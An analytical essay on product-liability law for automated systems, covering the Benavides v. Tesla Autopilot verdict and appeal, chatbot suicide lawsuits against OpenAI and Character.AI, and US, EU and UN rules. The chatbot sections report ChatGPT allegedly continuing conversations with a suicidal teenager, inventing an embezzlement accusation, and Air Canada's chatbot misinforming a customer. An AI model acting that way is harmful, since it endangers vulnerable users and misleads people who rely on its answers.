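On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, an undivided two-lane country road in Florida. Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him use it there. The car capped his cruising speed at 45 mph, but he overrode the cap by pressing the accelerator. He was doing 62 mph when he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

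The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alert nor braked. It had earlier displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it.

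McGee had owned the car for three months and had received 23 strikeouts, the lockouts that Tesla imposes for inattention. He often cleared them by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive. On his last trip he had received one strikeout and five audible warnings, and one more warning would have brought another strikeout. Because a driver could clear the lockout in seconds, it was a soft limit in practice. An expert for the plaintiffs proposed disabling Autosteer for a week after three forced disengagements, which is stricter than Tesla's current rule of a week after five strikeouts.

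Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation, but let a jury decide their claims of defective design and failure to warn.

Tesla defended Autopilot's design by arguing that it met the standards of 2019 and that, under SAE International's guidance, the driver of a Level 2 car decides when to use the system. The plaintiffs replied that General Motors already kept its Super Cruise system off unsuitable roads, and that the NTSB had asked Tesla for such a limit in 2017. Judge Bloom found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Tesla had let drivers rely on Autopilot where it knew the system was unlikely to work.

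The plaintiffs' experts conceded that a road restriction would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car. On the facts alone, I think this is Tesla's best point, but an accident can have more than one legal cause.

McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would avoid crashes. Bloom held that a jury could find that the design had made McGee complacent and that he and Tesla had both substantially contributed to the crash.

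The messages on the car's screen told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but not what could happen if he didn't. Florida law requires a warning to make the danger apparent, so Bloom treated these messages as instructions rather than warnings. The manual did mention injury and death, but McGee had not read it. Failing to read the manual would normally defeat the claim, since a better-worded manual would not have reached him either. But an expert had testified that the electronic manual was hard to access, so Bloom let the jury decide whether Tesla was to blame for McGee not reading it.

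Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn of a danger as obvious as not watching the road. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, which was less obvious given the system's name and Elon Musk's claims about it. Two days before the crash, Musk had predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments,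 as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported.

It mattered that the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that in most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing. A carmaker can therefore owe $243 million or nothing for the same missing limit, depending on whether the victim was a bystander or the driver mostly at fault.

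### The appeal

Tesla has appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups argue for reversal in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in July. According to the brief, the plaintiffs faulted the car for lacking a road restriction, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. The groups argue that ordinary consumers would not have expected these features because none was industry custom in 2019. They add that jurors tend to judge old products by newer standards.

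The plaintiffs claimed only that a car with Autopilot needs these features, not that every car does. A carmaker could therefore reduce its liability by offering no driver assistance, and drivers would lose technology that might save lives.

The argument is fairly strong for automatic braking, where the brief cites the risk that a car will brake for a phantom hazard and be hit from behind. It is much weaker for the road restriction. General Motors' system shows that such a limit was feasible, even if it was not customary, and the brief names no comparable danger from leaving Autosteer off. If liability made carmakers more cautious about Level 2 systems, the public would not lose much safety, because the insurance institute found that these systems did not lower crash rates. The verdict doesn't settle whether a road restriction is required, because the plaintiffs gave the jury several alleged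 defects to consider.

Punitive damages may be the most vulnerable part of the verdict. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that Florida reserves them for misconduct close to manslaughter. It cites *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 case about the Delray Beach crash, in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages because Autopilot was state of the art and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. On that view, warnings can protect a maker from punitive damages even if they do not make the design safe. The plaintiffs argued before trial that Tesla had known since 2016 that drivers were misusing Autopilot and had delayed a fix to collect more data. Fortune (2025) reported that Bloom thought a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life for the sake of its product and profits.

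The two sides also disagree about how to calculate Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is generally three times the compensation. Bloom based the cap on the full $129 million in compensation, whereas the Chamber would base it only on Tesla's share.

| Possible outcome | Punitive damages | Total against Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $200 million | $243 million |
| The cap applies to Tesla's share | $128 million | $170 million |
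| Punitive damages equal Tesla's share | $43 million | $85 million |
| No punitive damages | None | $43 million |
| Tesla wins on liability | None | None |

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to reverse the verdict, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending after the July briefs.

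### Chatbots and terms of use

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI that August for defective design and failure to warn, among other claims. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents allege that OpenAI has technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This resembles the complaint against Tesla, which can detect the wrong kind of road but lets Autosteer run there.

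OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused a teenager's suicide, and attributes the harm to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of it. The company cited terms that prohibit teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and anyone from using it for self-harm or to bypass its safeguards (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*).

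The claim that such use was unforeseeable is hard to accept, because OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A rule in the terms of use is also the weakest form of notice, because few people read the terms and someone in a crisis is unlikely to be thinking about them. OpenAI has a better argument on causation. It says that Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT.

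OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, according to the law-firm article *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death*. This supports both sides, because it shows that the company warned him but also that its system repeatedly recognised the danger while the conversations continued. Ending them would not necessarily have been safer, since a suicidal teenager might have felt abandoned. The reasonable alternative might have been to hand the conversation over to a person or alert his parents, and OpenAI has since added parental controls with such alerts.

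In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed in May 2025. Character.AI argued that its chatbot was a service and its output was protected speech. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), Conway treated the chatbot as a product for claims about specific design features and was not prepared at that stage to hold that its output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

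Her distinction between features and output favours claims about missing limits. A plaintiff can describe an age check or a session cap as an alternative design, and an expert can estimate what it would have cost. It is much harder to specify an alternative design for a single bad sentence, because even the developer cannot fully explain why a language model produced it.

The rulings of 2026 have mostly been about procedure. In February a California court coordinated twelve suits alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit, about a man who killed his mother and himself, in favour of a similar one in state court, Courthouse News reported. Neither court decided whether ChatGPT was defective or whether the terms of use are a defence.

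Warnings helped OpenAI win a defamation case. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI argued that its terms warn users that ChatGPT invents facts (Ballard Spahr, 2024). A Georgia court let the suit go ahead in early 2024 but ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the warnings meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact. The journalist had checked the claim and never published it. Defamation depends on what the reader believes, so a warning can prevent the harm itself, which it can't do when a car fails to stop.

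Even when an AI system only gives information, correct information elsewhere may not protect its operator from liability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible when its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, although another page of its website stated the rule correctly. The tribunal saw no reason why the customer should have known which to trust.

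### Laws that require notices and laws that forbid a use

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on notices. It covers companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could think otherwise. At least every three hours, it must also remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. The law also imposes some firmer duties. For example, operators must take measures to keep sexually explicit images from minors, and they may not run a companion chatbot without a protocol for dealing with suicidal users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

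Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Professionals may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and, with the client's consent, for keeping records, but the AI may not talk to clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions on its own. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The makers of the therapy app Ash responded by blocking users in Illinois, so the app itself enforced the legal limit.

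The evidence on disclaimers gives little reason to expect California's reminders to have much effect, especially since most users already know they are talking to software. But the Illinois law is easier to apply to apps that advertise therapy than to general-purpose chatbots, which may give someone much the same conversation without ever calling it therapy. The law may therefore remove the specialised products and leave people with chatbots that nobody designed or tested for therapy. People who can't afford a therapist lose the most, because their alternative may be no help at all.

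Complying with California's law does not protect an operator from other claims, because the law adds to existing duties. A company could display every reminder on time and still lose a lawsuit over its product's design.

### European and UN rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take reasonably foreseeable use into account. Recital 31, which guides courts in interpreting the directive, extends foreseeable use to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and gives the example of a machine operator whose concentration lapses.

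Under the same recital, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. They still matter because a product's presentation and instructions affect how much safety people may expect. A clear notice that a bird-identification app can't recognise mushrooms would lower those expectations, but a carmaker could hardly use a notice to excuse a system that it knew drivers would stop watching.

Two other rules would have helped the plaintiffs in *Benavides*. A maker owes the victim full compensation even if a third party, such as a careless driver, also contributed to the harm. Under that rule, Tesla would have owed the full amount and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. A maker also cannot exclude or limit its liability by contract, so terms of use would be a poor defence. But the directive provides only for compensation, and European awards are usually far smaller than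 American ones.

The AI Act's bans, including one on manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, have applied since February 2025. The high-risk rules, including Article 9, were due to follow in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems such as hiring software and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 9 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

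Those approval rules come largely from the United Nations, whose vehicle regulations apply in Europe, Japan and many other countries, but not in the United States. Some set hard limits on the types of road where a feature may be used. Under Regulation 79, a car may offer one kind of assisted lane change only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. Regulation 157 sets a similar condition for Level 3 lane-keeping. Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers driver assistance more broadly. It requires carmakers to monitor whether drivers are paying attention and to escalate the alerts if they are not, and it forbids misleading descriptions of what a system can do. Regulators in those countries have already decided some of the questions that the *Benavides* jury faced after a death.

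### Who gets the blame after an override

A warning creates a record that the user knew about a danger, and people seem to hold this against the user. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 US adults to act as jurors in a patient's lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 56.3% sided with the patient when there was no AI, and 72.9% did when the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50.0% sided with the patient, which was not significantly different from the result with no AI.

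Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient towards radiologists who had overruled it. This is sensible, because a radiologist who overrules 100 alerts, 99 of them false, may be doing the job well. A real jury hears only about the alert that was correct, unless the defence explains the other 99.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection. Participants judged only the doctor, so the study can't show whether a warning reduces the blame that jurors put on the AI's maker.

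If a warning can protect makers from liability, they have an incentive to warn too often. An extra alert costs the maker very little and may help in court, but it takes up the user's time and makes them less attentive to the next one. Comment l of the Restatement counteracts this incentive only when a plaintiff can show that a safer design was reasonable.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of an automated system can end up absorbing the blame for an accident, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the technology and its maker, even when the operator had little real control. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona, while its safety operator was looking away from the road. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The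 operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

The idea is a useful caution, but it doesn't excuse every operator. McGee chose to speed and to reach for his phone, and the jury's split seems fair given both his choices and Tesla's. The idea fits better when the user had no real chance to prevent the harm despite the warning, as when an employee has to approve hundreds of an agent's commands a day and one of them deletes a database.

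People may still put most of the blame on the human when a machine shares control. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues described to participants fatal crashes that either the driver or the car could have prevented. When both had erred, participants blamed the driver more than the car. They may therefore be slow to blame a manufacturer whose system failed to enforce a limit.

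### Whether enforcing a limit makes the maker answerable

Makers sometimes worry that enforcing a limit will make them liable whenever it fails. The risk depends mainly on what the limit does. If software takes control and causes a crash, the maker is an obvious defendant. Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died in the Ethiopian Airlines crash, in which its software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. If a car blocks Autosteer by mistake, the driver steers by hand, so the block is unlikely to cause injury. The risk from a hospital's block on a prescription is between these two, because delaying a drug can harm a patient.

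A limit that misses a case raises a different problem, because drivers may come to trust any road where the system engages. Under a consumer-expectation test, that trust could strengthen a claim when the map is wrong. Under US law, someone who undertakes to protect others can also be liable for doing so carelessly, if people rely on the protection or the carelessness increases their risk. With drones, reliance has not shifted much blame. The drone pilot who hit the firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles pleaded guilty despite his lawyers' point about the geofence.

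A company that leaves out a limit can also be held liable, as Tesla was. Plaintiffs can argue that it knew of the danger and could have prevented it, but chose only to warn. If a company adds a limit after an accident, US federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use the change to prove that the earlier design was defective. Plaintiffs can still use it to show that the limit was feasible, if the company disputes that.

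Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in 2027, will generally make the person in the driving seat immune from prosecution for how the car drives while an authorised self-driving system is in control. The company behind the system will answer to the regulator instead. The car must give the person enough time to take over before it leaves the conditions it can handle, and the immunity lasts until that time runs out. With a Level 2 system, the driver remains responsible throughout, even on a road where the maker could have prevented the system from turning on.
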